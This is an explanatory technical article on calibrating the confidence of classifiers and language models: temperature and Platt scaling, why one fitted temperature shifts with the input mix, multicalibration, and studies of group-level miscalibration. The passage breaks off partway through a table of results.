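# Does one calibration parameter stay valid across inputs, and when must it be re-tuned?

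## Calibration, temperature and what it means for a correction to stay valid

Many machine-learning systems attach a probability, called their confidence, to their answers. An image classifier may label a photograph "heron" with probability 0.9, and a language model may give 90% to its answer to an exam question or to an event happening next year. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Overconfidence is more common.

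To correct a model's confidence, engineers often fit a single number on a set of questions with known answers, called the calibration set. They choose the number that best matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on those questions, then apply it to every later input. The correction takes little compute and often works well on data that resemble the calibration set. Whether it keeps working across inputs depends partly on what "working" means, which requires a few exact definitions.

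### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every p between 0 and 1, answers with confidence p are right with probability p. No finite sample can confirm this for every p, so researchers use summaries. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at a confidence of 0.9 and five at 0.6:

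| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| All ten (mean 0.75) | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here +0.05. It suggests a slightly overconfident model and hides two larger errors that nearly cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling. It sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers n_m in the bin:

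$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

With one bin per row of the table, that gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a correction should raise or lower confidence. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a comparison of confidence judgments by people and chatbots, Claude Sonnet was underconfident about its finished answers in one study and overconfident in the next. Two such results could have the same ECE but require opposite corrections.

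Log loss and the Brier score are calculated for each answer and then averaged. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so at a reported probability of 0.9, a right answer has a log loss of 0.105 and a wrong one 2.303. The Brier score is the squared error, which is 0.01 and 0.81 for the same two answers. Over the ten answers, log loss averages 0.788 and the Brier score 0.265. If the model had reported 0.6 on the first five questions and 0.8 on the others, ECE would be zero, log loss 0.587 and the Brier score 0.20. If it had reported 0.7 on all ten, ECE would also be zero, but log loss would be 0.611 and the Brier score 0.21. Unlike ECE, both scores reward a model for distinguishing its weaker answers from its stronger ones, and both are best in expectation when the model reports the true probability. Some studies, including *Small Edits, Shifting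 Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of language models on edited French inputs, sum the squared errors over all answer options, which doubles the Brier score when there are two options.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A classifier that chooses among K options first computes a raw score, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T beforehand:

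$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A T above 1 softens the probabilities towards an even split, a T below 1 sharpens them, and T = 1 leaves them alone.

With two outcomes, the logit of a probability p is its log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.197. Setting T = 2 halves the logit to 1.099, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and the confidence falls to 0.75. The same T lowers 0.60 only to 0.55 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. No single T could correct the confidences in the table above, because the answers at 0.9 need a T of about 5.4 and those at 0.6 need about 0.29.

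To fit T, engineers freeze the model, run it on the calibration set and pick the value with the lowest log loss. Some studies minimise ECE instead. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that minimising log loss is easy because it is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. If the model gets them all right, log loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, so fitting T on too small a calibration set can make an overconfident model worse. The paper also shows that, at the minimum, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average that the rescaled probabilities imply, so fitting T enforces only this one equality between averages.

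Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b, and outputs σ(az + b), where σ converts a logit back to a probability. Fitting again minimises log loss on the calibration set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for binary questions, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = 1/T, but still recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective method of its kind. The intercept matters when confidence refers to an event. If the events that a forecaster puts at 50% happen 30% of the time, temperature scaling leaves the forecast at 50%, whereas an intercept of −0.85 lowers it to 30%.

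Because T is positive, dividing by it keeps the options in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits with this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the options within one question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also treats the ranking of confidences across questions as fixed, which is true with two options but not always with the four used there. For example, if one question has probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, the top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.67 at T = 0.5, so the less confident answer becomes the more confident one.

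### From Cox's slope to neural networks

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed checking a set of probability forecasts by regressing the outcomes on the forecasts' log odds and looking at the slope. Mattei and Loureiro identify this as apparently the first use of temperature scaling, since the slope is 1/T. A calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 1. If the slope is above 1, the probabilities "do not vary enough", in Cox's words, and if it is below 1, they "vary too much". For example, an overconfident model that needs T = 2 has a slope of 0.5.

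Cox described the slope as a measure of spread. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, trace how medical researchers came to call it the "calibration slope" and to rely on it too heavily. Of the 33 validation papers they examined, 17 reported no other measure of calibration. They took an equation for predicting a difference in blood pressure, whose slope was 1.015, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. This made every prediction too high but left the slope unchanged. Reporting the intercept as well reveals that error, but not every error. The calzone software documentation, in *COX calibration analysis*, describes a model that is overconfident near 0 and 1 and underconfident in between, and that can still have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

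Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method for neural networks. They found that networks of the time were far less calibrated than older, smaller ones, and that fitting one number, the temperature, removed most of the error. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. It fell less on a set of news articles, from 8.02% to 4.11%, and did not improve on another where it was already below 1%. More flexible corrections did no better on the images. Fitting a separate multiplier for each class gave almost the same multiplier for all of them, and fitting a full matrix raised ECE on the CIFAR-100 network to 25.49%.

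Guo and colleagues state that these results assume the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 5,000 images for validation and tested on 10,000 others from the same collection. The experiment is strong evidence that T carries over to new images of that sort, but it did not test T on any other kind of data.

### Which temperature, and which confidence

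The calibration temperature is easy to confuse with a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. Both use the same formula, but users set the sampling temperature by hand to vary the text rather than fitting it to labelled answers. A model can run at a sampling temperature of 1.0 while a researcher divides its answer logits by 3.3 to compute confidence.

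Raising the sampling temperature does not stop a model from stating too much confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, accuracy held at around 37% and mean stated confidence stayed near 50%, and the model was overconfident throughout, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the Brier scores of its confidence estimates were stable across three sampling temperatures. However, agreement among repeated answers fell from 66% to 30% in the forecasting sweep, so anyone who uses agreement as a confidence measure has to hold the sampling temperature fixed.

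Confidence also comes in more than one kind. Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Many deployed models don't expose token probabilities, so stated confidence is the practical choice, but it measures something different. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two across four models and two sets of questions. Right answers had higher token-based confidence than wrong ones 62% to 80% of the time, and higher numerical stated confidence 51% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer or replace it with "I don't know".

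The size of the calibration error also differs between kinds of confidence. On 2,487 medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found a lower Brier score for token probabilities than for stated confidence in every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* found that Gemini 3 Pro's ECE was 0.216 for self-reported confidence and 0.119 for a measure based on consistency over 20 repetitions, although the intervals overlap. A temperature fitted to one kind of confidence therefore can't be assumed to suit another. Temperature also can't change a stated confidence of 100%, because the logit of 1 is infinite and stays infinite when divided by any T. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4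 31B gave that confidence on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark.

### Valid on average, or valid for each kind of input

Even if the model, the prompt and the kind of confidence all stay fixed, saying that a correction stays valid could mean two things.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half on arithmetic and half on geography, each with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 45 of the 50 arithmetic questions and 35 of the 50 geography questions right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the fitted temperature is 1 and ECE is zero. The model has pooled calibration, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average over the whole mix. But it is underconfident by 10 points on arithmetic and overconfident by 10 points on geography. Fitted separately, arithmetic would need T = 0.63 and geography T = 1.64. The model is far from group-wise calibration, which requires confidence to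 match accuracy within each kind of input, and no pooled measurement will reveal this.

The temperature of 1 will stay correct on a new batch of questions, apart from sampling error, as long as half of them are arithmetic. If geography rises to 80% of the batch, accuracy drops to 74% and the right pooled temperature becomes 1.33, although the model answers each kind of question exactly as well as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer given the input stays the same. A model that is calibrated within every group stays calibrated under this shift, because it is calibrated on any mix of those groups. However, a model can be calibrated on one mix without being calibrated within each group.

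Fitting T by log loss targets calibration only on the pooled data. The equation that determines T constrains an average over the calibration set, so errors in one group can offset errors in another. Stevens and Poppe describe a similar distinction in medicine, where earlier papers took calibration to mean agreement on average and more recent ones require it in increasingly fine subgroups. How much pooled and subgroup calibration differ in practice depends on whether different kinds of input need different temperatures.

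### One temperature carried from task to task

Researchers routinely rely on more than what pooled calibration guarantees. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied when language models change their answers after receiving advice, which required calibrated confidence. The main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. On 40,000 such questions held out from that experiment, the model was right 75.6% of the time, and the temperature with the lowest ECE was 3.3. This large correction lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 80%, and it still left an ECE of 0.09.

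The team then kept T = 3.3 for all later experiments with this model, including multiple-choice maths problems and four-option questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the model scored 40.5%. They fitted new temperatures for other models, such as 2.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.5 for GPT-4o, so in effect they assumed that T depends on the model but not on the questions. The calibration figures they give for Gemma 3 12B come from the latitude task.

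A temperature of 3.3 may not suit the other tasks equally well. With two options, a lead of 4.6 logits for the top answer gives a confidence of 80% at this temperature. With four options and three tied rivals, the same lead gives 57%. It is unclear from the latitude questions whether that is the right amount of softening. One later task, picking the even number out of two, was so easy that the model was right every time. With no errors to fit, minimising log loss would push T towards zero. That experiment counted changes of answer, so the temperature did not affect its result. The temperature could matter more for SimpleQA and the maths problems, because the team's regressions used the rescaled confidences both as a predictor and as an outcome.

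Other studies reuse T on inputs closer to those it was fitted on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fitted its temperature on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and used it on 1,000 others from the same set, the case Guo and colleagues tested. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* fitted T on original French inputs and held it fixed for edited versions of the test inputs. It also fitted separate temperatures on edited inputs, so readers can compare them with the fixed one.

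## What theory says about one parameter fitting every input

A fitted temperature stays valid for new questions if fitting on those questions would have given the same value. This depends on which quantity the fit matches. The formulas are simpler with the inverse temperature β = 1/T, because scaling then multiplies every logit by β. An overconfident model needs a β below 1.

### What the fit matches

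Take a question i with logits z_i1 to z_iK and right answer y_i. After scaling, its log loss is

$$\ell_i(\beta) = -\beta z_{i,y_i} + \ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\beta z_{ik})$$

As β changes, the second term changes at a rate of Σ_k q_ik z_ik, where the q_ik are the rescaled probabilities. That sum is the logit the right answer would have on average if those probabilities were true. Mattei and Loureiro average over the n calibration questions and set the slope to zero, so the best β satisfies

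$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} q_{ik}(\beta)\,z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit the model gave to the correct answers, and the right side is the average logit its rescaled probabilities imply. If the correct answers have lower logits on average than the probabilities imply, β must decrease until the two sides are equal. This condition, which statisticians call moment matching, is the earlier equality between actual and implied log loss, written in logits.

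With two options, only the lead of the model's answer over the alternative matters. Call that lead z, and let p = σ(βz) be the rescaled confidence. The condition becomes

$$\sum_i z_i\,(p_i - a_i) = 0$$

where a_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. So the fit cancels a version of the signed gap in which each answer counts in proportion to its raw logit. An answer with a raw confidence of 0.90 counts 5.4 times as much as one at 0.60.

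The curvature of the log loss, its second derivative, measures how steeply the loss rises as β moves away from the best value. Mattei and Loureiro show that this curvature equals the variance of the logits under the rescaled probabilities, averaged over questions. With two options the variance is z²p(1−p), where z is the difference between the two logits and p is the rescaled confidence. The variance is zero for an answer at 0.50, peaks at a confidence of about 0.92 and falls again as confidence approaches 1. It is 11 times as large at 0.90 as at 0.60, so a calibration set made up mostly of answers near 0.50 contains little information about β.

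### The fitted value as a weighted average

Suppose the inputs come in several kinds. Let m(x) be the share of inputs of kind x, and let β(x), the local best value, be the β that minimises log loss on that kind alone. A kind has to be broader than a single question with a fixed answer, because the best β for one two-option question is infinite if the model is right and zero if it is wrong, and neither value is useful.

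Close to β(x), the loss on kind x is roughly a parabola, and its slope at any β is about v(x)(β − β(x)), where v(x) is the curvature. The global fit makes the slopes cancel across the whole mix:

$$\sum_x m(x)\,v(x)\,\bigl(\beta^{*}-\beta(x)\bigr) \approx 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta^{*} \approx \frac{\sum_x m(x)\,v(x)\,\beta(x)}{\sum_x m(x)\,v(x)}$$

The global β* is therefore roughly an average of the local values, weighted by how common each kind of input is and by its curvature. The approximation becomes exact if v(x) stands for the average curvature between β* and β(x), so the global value always lies between the smallest and largest local values. It is the same for every mix of inputs only if all the local values are equal, because the best value for a mix of only one kind is that kind's β(x).

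We can measure how much a global temperature depends on the input mix by how much β(x) varies. The temperature is the same for any mix if β(x) is constant, but otherwise it depends on the calibration set as well as the model.

### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a model answers every question at a confidence of 0.90. It is right 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. Group A needs no correction (β = 1), while group B needs T = 5.42 (β = 0.18). Because all the raw confidences are equal, the fitted temperature simply brings them to the overall accuracy:

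| Share of A / B | Overall accuracy | Fitted T | Confidence after scaling | Signed gap in A | Signed gap in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 / 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | – |
| 80 / 20 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.84 | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.66 | 3.31 | 0.66 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.60 | 5.42 | 0.60 | – | 0 |

As with the arithmetic and geography questions, only the mix changes, yet the right pooled temperature ranges from 1 to 5.42. If an engineer fits T = 2.0 on an even mix and then serves an 80/20 mix, the model is underconfident by 9 points overall. Refitting brings the pooled gap back to zero but raises the error in group B from +0.15 to +0.24. The ECE over the whole mix is zero in every row.

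The example also shows that the weighted average can be inaccurate. If we take the curvature at the fitted value, where both groups have a confidence of 0.75, the two weights are equal and the formula gives β = 0.59 instead of the exact 0.50. The error arises because the local values, 1 and 0.18, are too far apart for a parabola to describe the loss well. If we use the average curvatures, the formula is exact, and group B gets 61% of the weight although it makes up half the questions.

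A more flexible correction of the confidence would do no better. Both groups have the same raw confidence, so any function of that confidence alone gives them the same corrected confidence. Separating them requires information about the input, such as its topic.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira described the general case in 2000. If some value of a parameter describes the data exactly, maximum-likelihood fitting finds it whatever the mix of inputs. If no value does, the model is misspecified, and the fitted value is a compromise that changes with the mix of inputs even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Fitting T by log loss is a maximum-likelihood fit with one parameter, and Mattei and Loureiro note that with enough data it converges to the tempered model closest to the true process. Closeness is averaged over inputs, so a different mix can have a different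 closest model.

Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each example by how much more common its kind is in the new data than in the old. To move from the even mix to the 80/20 mix, each question from A gets a weight of 1.6 and each question from B gets 0.4. The weighted fit gives T = 1.33 without any new labels. This method corrects only the pooled temperature, and it requires knowing the new mix.

### When one temperature is exactly right

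Two lines of theory describe cases where a single temperature provably does the whole job. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, consider an event that happens half the time. Within each outcome the inputs follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same spread, and a linear model turns each input into one logit. Suppose these logits average +m when the event happens and −m when it doesn't, with variance s² both times. Bayes' rule then gives the true log odds at a logit of z:

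$$\ln\frac{P(\text{event}\mid z)}{P(\text{no event}\mid z)} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,z$$

The right-hand side is a constant times z, so setting β = 2m/s² eliminates the calibration error. This works even for a badly trained linear model, as long as its logits have the correct sign on average.

However, the theorem is about calibration over the whole mix of inputs, which need not extend to each input. Suppose, for example, that every input consists of two independent measurements, each averaging +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, with variance 1. The true log odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂. A model that ignores the second measurement and outputs 4x₁ is overconfident, and T = 2 calibrates it perfectly. At x₁ = 1 it then gives a probability of 0.88, but the true probability is 0.98 if x₂ is also 1 and 0.50 if x₂ is −1. If later inputs with x₁ = 1 mostly have a low second measurement, the same T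 will leave the model overconfident on them. In this setting, one temperature suits every input only if the model's log odds are a constant multiple of the true log odds.

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) separates the same two standards in a high-dimensional theoretical model. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to about 0.1%, which would satisfy most users. But inputs with the same rescaled confidence still differed in their best achievable confidence, and they differed more near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

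The other optimality result is Bayesian. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, consider a statistician who knows the form of the process behind the data and needs to estimate only its temperature. Doing so recovers the true temperature and gives the best possible predictor. That predictor averages over all the weights compatible with the data, whereas an ordinary network uses a single set of weights. Clarté and colleagues point out that when such a network has many parameters relative to the data, tuning T does not recover the true temperature even if the form of the model is right, though it can still improve calibration. In one of their simulations of a misspecified model, a temperature of 1.24 cut ECE from 2.1% to 1.2%.

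Outside these cases, the ideal correction usually has a different form. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) keep the normal distributions but let the two outcomes have different means and spreads. The true log odds are then a quadratic function of the model's logit, so the right temperature depends on the model's confidence. If the spreads are equal, a slope and an intercept are enough. Temperature alone is enough only if the intercept is also zero, and they see no reason to expect that in practice.

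In Mattei and Loureiro's tests, using a curve of the wrong shape made little practical difference. Plain temperature scaling lowered log loss by an average of 0.0142 across 2,184 combinations of model, dataset and data split, all on binary tabular problems. Adding an intercept brought the reduction to 0.0154, and adding a quadratic term brought it to 0.0181. Temperature scaling with some smoothing reached 0.0167, more than the unsmoothed fit with an intercept. The test data came from the same datasets as the calibration data, so these numbers measure the effect of a wrong curve on a stable mix of inputs, and the effect of a changing mix could be quite different. Mattei and Loureiro list temperature scaling's good performance as an open question, since theory rarely makes it the best choice.

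### A changed base rate needs an intercept

In the example with groups A and B, the chance of a right answer given the input stayed the same. A base rate can also change while the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated on a set of events, half of which happen. Later only 20% happen, but the events that happen resemble the earlier ones that did, and the same is true of those that don't.

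By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event equal the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. The evidence is as strong as before, and the prior odds have dropped from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4. Every forecast's odds therefore have to shrink by a factor of 4, which lowers every logit by the same 1.386:

| Forecast at the old base rate | Right forecast at the new one | T that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
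| 0.90 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

High forecasts need softening and low ones need sharpening, so no single temperature comes close to fitting them all. An intercept of −1.386 fits them exactly, with the slope unchanged. This is consistent with the formula that Berta and colleagues derive for normal distributions, where the base rates appear only in the constant term. With more than two outcomes, each outcome needs its own constant.

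The argument also applies to a model's confidence in its own answers, if "right" and "wrong" are the two outcomes. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60% while the spread of confidences stays the same among right answers and among wrong ones, every logit has to fall by 0.98. A drop in accuracy could also come from a shift towards harder questions, which needs a different correction, so the drop alone isn't enough to choose between them.

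### Confidence that cannot fall below one half

An intercept is also the only way out for a model that is more often wrong than right but always sounds fairly sure. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a floor on the calibration error for this case. Suppose every confidence is a number above 0.5, meant as the probability that the answer is right, and the model's accuracy is below 0.5. Then for every temperature,

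$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

A confidence above 0.5 has a positive logit, and dividing that logit by a positive T leaves it positive, so every rescaled confidence stays above 0.5. Mean confidence is therefore above 0.5 while accuracy is below it, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is greater than 0.5 minus accuracy. ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of this gap, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the gap but not in ECE, so ECE is also greater than 0.5 minus accuracy.

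If a model states 95% confidence on every question but is right on only 30% of them, a temperature of T = 10 lowers its confidence to 0.57 and leaves an ECE of 0.27. Raising T further brings ECE towards 0.20 but never below it, a limit that several small language models reach in practice. A higher T also moves all confidences closer to 0.5. Platt scaling can move them below 0.5 through its intercept, and it keeps their order as long as its slope is positive.

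The lowest confidence that temperature scaling can produce depends on whether it rescales a single stated probability or the logits of all K options. If it rescales all K logits, the top option's probability can fall as low as 1/K. With four options that floor is 25%, so a model with 40% accuracy can reach an average confidence of 40%.

That lower floor doesn't help much when only some of the classes are plausible. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes sees a photograph that is equally likely to show either of two bird species. It strongly favours one of them and gives the other 99 classes equal logits. Lowering its confidence in the first species to the correct 0.50 spreads the remaining 0.50 evenly over 99 classes, so the second species gets about 0.005 instead of 0.50.

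Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a general version. Their result covers models that fit their training labels confidently, give all the wrong classes similar logits, and change little between nearby inputs. When classes overlap, the error of such a model grows with the overlap, even if someone picks T knowing the true probabilities. With many classes, the model does no better than random guessing. They measure error over the whole set of probabilities, which is stricter than ECE. In the bird example, a model whose top answer has a confidence of 0.50 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses the runners-up's probabilities, but a milder one for anyone who needs only the confidence in the top answer.

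### Calibration for every input, and for many groups

Without assumptions about the data, no finite calibration set can guarantee that a model's confidence is right for each individual input. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of a long series of events, none of which repeats. Every event might really have a 70% chance, or 70% of the events might be certain to happen and the rest certain not to, with no pattern that anyone could learn from the inputs. The records would look alike in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether 70% is right for each event or only on average.

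Clarté and colleagues cite a related 2020 proof by Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas. It shows that corrections that never map two different confidences to the same value, such as temperature scaling, cannot guarantee even pooled calibration without assumptions about the data. Methods that merge confidences into a few bins can provide this guarantee as the calibration set grows, because they can count the outcomes in each bin.

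Between pooled calibration and calibration for every input lies multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on fairness. It asks for calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap, so that a question can count as geography, as short and as written in French at the same time. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition for a predictor f, an outcome Y and a family of grouping functions h as

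$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad\text{for every } h$$

If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this means that confidence matches frequency in that group at every level of confidence. More general functions h give some inputs more weight than others. Ordinary calibration is the case where h is always 1.

Multicalibration helps when the mix of inputs changes because of its weights. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times as common input x is in the new data as in the old. Under covariate shift, the average error on the new data equals the average error on the old data with each input weighted by w(x). If w is one of the grouping functions, that weighted average is already zero, so the predictor stays calibrated. Wu and colleagues credit this result to Kim and others. In the example with groups A and B, the ratio is always one constant on A and another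 on B. A predictor that gives 0.90 in A and 0.60 in B therefore stays calibrated on any mix of the two, even one that nobody foresaw when fitting it, a property researchers call universal adaptability.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyze the case where the conditions hold only approximately. The error on the new data grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest function in the family, so the guarantee does not protect against a shift along a dimension that no group captures. If the predictor meets the condition to within α, and later inputs all come from a group that made up a share s of the calibration data, the error is guaranteed only to be at most α/s. With α = 0.01 and a group that made up 5% of the data, that allows an average error of 20 percentage points.

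To reach multicalibration, Ye and Li start from any existing model and correct its predictions in a loop. In each round, an auditing step fits a small model, such as a decision tree, to the remaining errors to find a group or confidence range where the predictions are too high or too low on average. The algorithm measures the largest such bias on a second set of labelled data, then shifts the predictions to reduce it. The loop stops once the largest bias falls below the tolerance.

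Ye and Li's guarantee requires more labelled examples as the family of groups becomes more complex. The number also rises with 1/α², so halving the tolerance α takes about four times as many. If each round uses fresh labels, the requirement is also multiplied by the number of rounds, which can grow with 1/α², and halving the tolerance may then take 16 times as many. In their simulations, finer groups and narrower confidence ranges improved calibration within groups but could slightly raise the overall squared error, particularly when they split the data into many small cells. A single temperature needs almost no labelled data, but it doesn't protect calibration within groups.

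These results assume that the chance of each outcome given the input stays fixed. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to cases where it changes, by letting the grouping functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. They show that this can easily make the condition too strict. If the grouping functions include h(x, y) = y, the predictor must equal the outcome itself, which is impossible when outcomes are noisy. A change in base rate calls for grouping functions that depend on the outcome, because its density ratio depends only on the outcome. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 that is right at one base rate is wrong at another, so an engineer still has to estimate the new base rate, however the old data are grouped.

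## Measured variation with the model, prompt and task held fixed

Researchers test whether different kinds of input need different temperatures by keeping the model and prompt fixed, dividing the inputs into groups and comparing the signed gap in each group.

The simplest way to divide the inputs is by type of question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The request for an answer and a probability was the same for every question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about the spatial and book questions but slightly underconfident about the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four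 types. With 50 questions per type, sampling error in accuracy can reach 7 points, so chance could explain Flash-Lite's slight underconfidence but not its severe overconfidence on the spatial and book questions.

Pooling hides such differences because positive and negative gaps cancel. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a pooled signed gap of +0.027 was the sum of larger positive and negative contributions, one of them +0.057. Dividing by topic can also be too coarse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined a predictor of whether answers from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, are right. The predictor had been corrected topic by topic. Among computer-security answers that it scored at 70–80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% where the model's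 written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, though confidence was almost the same in both groups. These scores come from a separate predictor, not the model's own confidence, so they illustrate the cancellation without measuring it in Qwen3-8B itself.

### Finding regions without labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for groups like these without naming them in advance. They define a miscalibration field, which gives the expected error at each input x:

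$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and f(X) is the model's confidence. The field has the opposite sign to the signed gap, so it is negative where the model is overconfident.

One answer says almost nothing about the field. At a confidence of 0.7, the error is +0.3 if the answer is right and −0.7 if it is wrong, whatever the true chance was. The method therefore averages the errors r_i = y_i − f_i of similar inputs:

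$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The weight K is close to 1 for inputs that are near each other and close to 0 for distant ones.

The hard part is deciding which inputs are near each other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to rearrange the language model's internal representations of the questions so that questions with similar errors end up together. They train it to maximize the squared local averages of these errors. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors cancel and the average is close to zero, so separating them improves the objective. Isolating every question could also improve it, but each "average" would then be a single answer's error, so a penalty discourages neighbourhoods with a total weight below 20. They use 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing the network's settings,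 and 10% for testing.

The first test of the method used artificial data with a known true field. The 10,000 points formed three clusters, and the true log odds were shifted by −1, 0 or +1 relative to the model's confidence, depending on the cluster. An answer at 0.80 was therefore right about 60%, 80% or 92% of the time. Over the whole set the model looked nearly calibrated, because the errors in the −1 and +1 clusters cancelled. The method was given only the points, the confidences and the outcomes, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on test data. In a second test, where the error rose and fell smoothly across the inputs, the estimates got worse mainly when the error was both small and rapidly changing.

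### Forty-eight pairs of model and dataset

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice exams: MMLU, which covers many subjects; MMLU-Pro, its harder successor; and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The fourth, HH-RLHF, asks which of two responses a human preferred. They computed confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters, using one prompt format for the exams and another for the preferences.

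In each of the 48 pairs they marked an overconfident region and an underconfident one, wherever the estimated error was larger than 0.05. They then compared the worse of the two with the whole test set, using smooth ECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins. The table gives the excess error in the worse region for four of the models:

| Model | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
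| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.064 |
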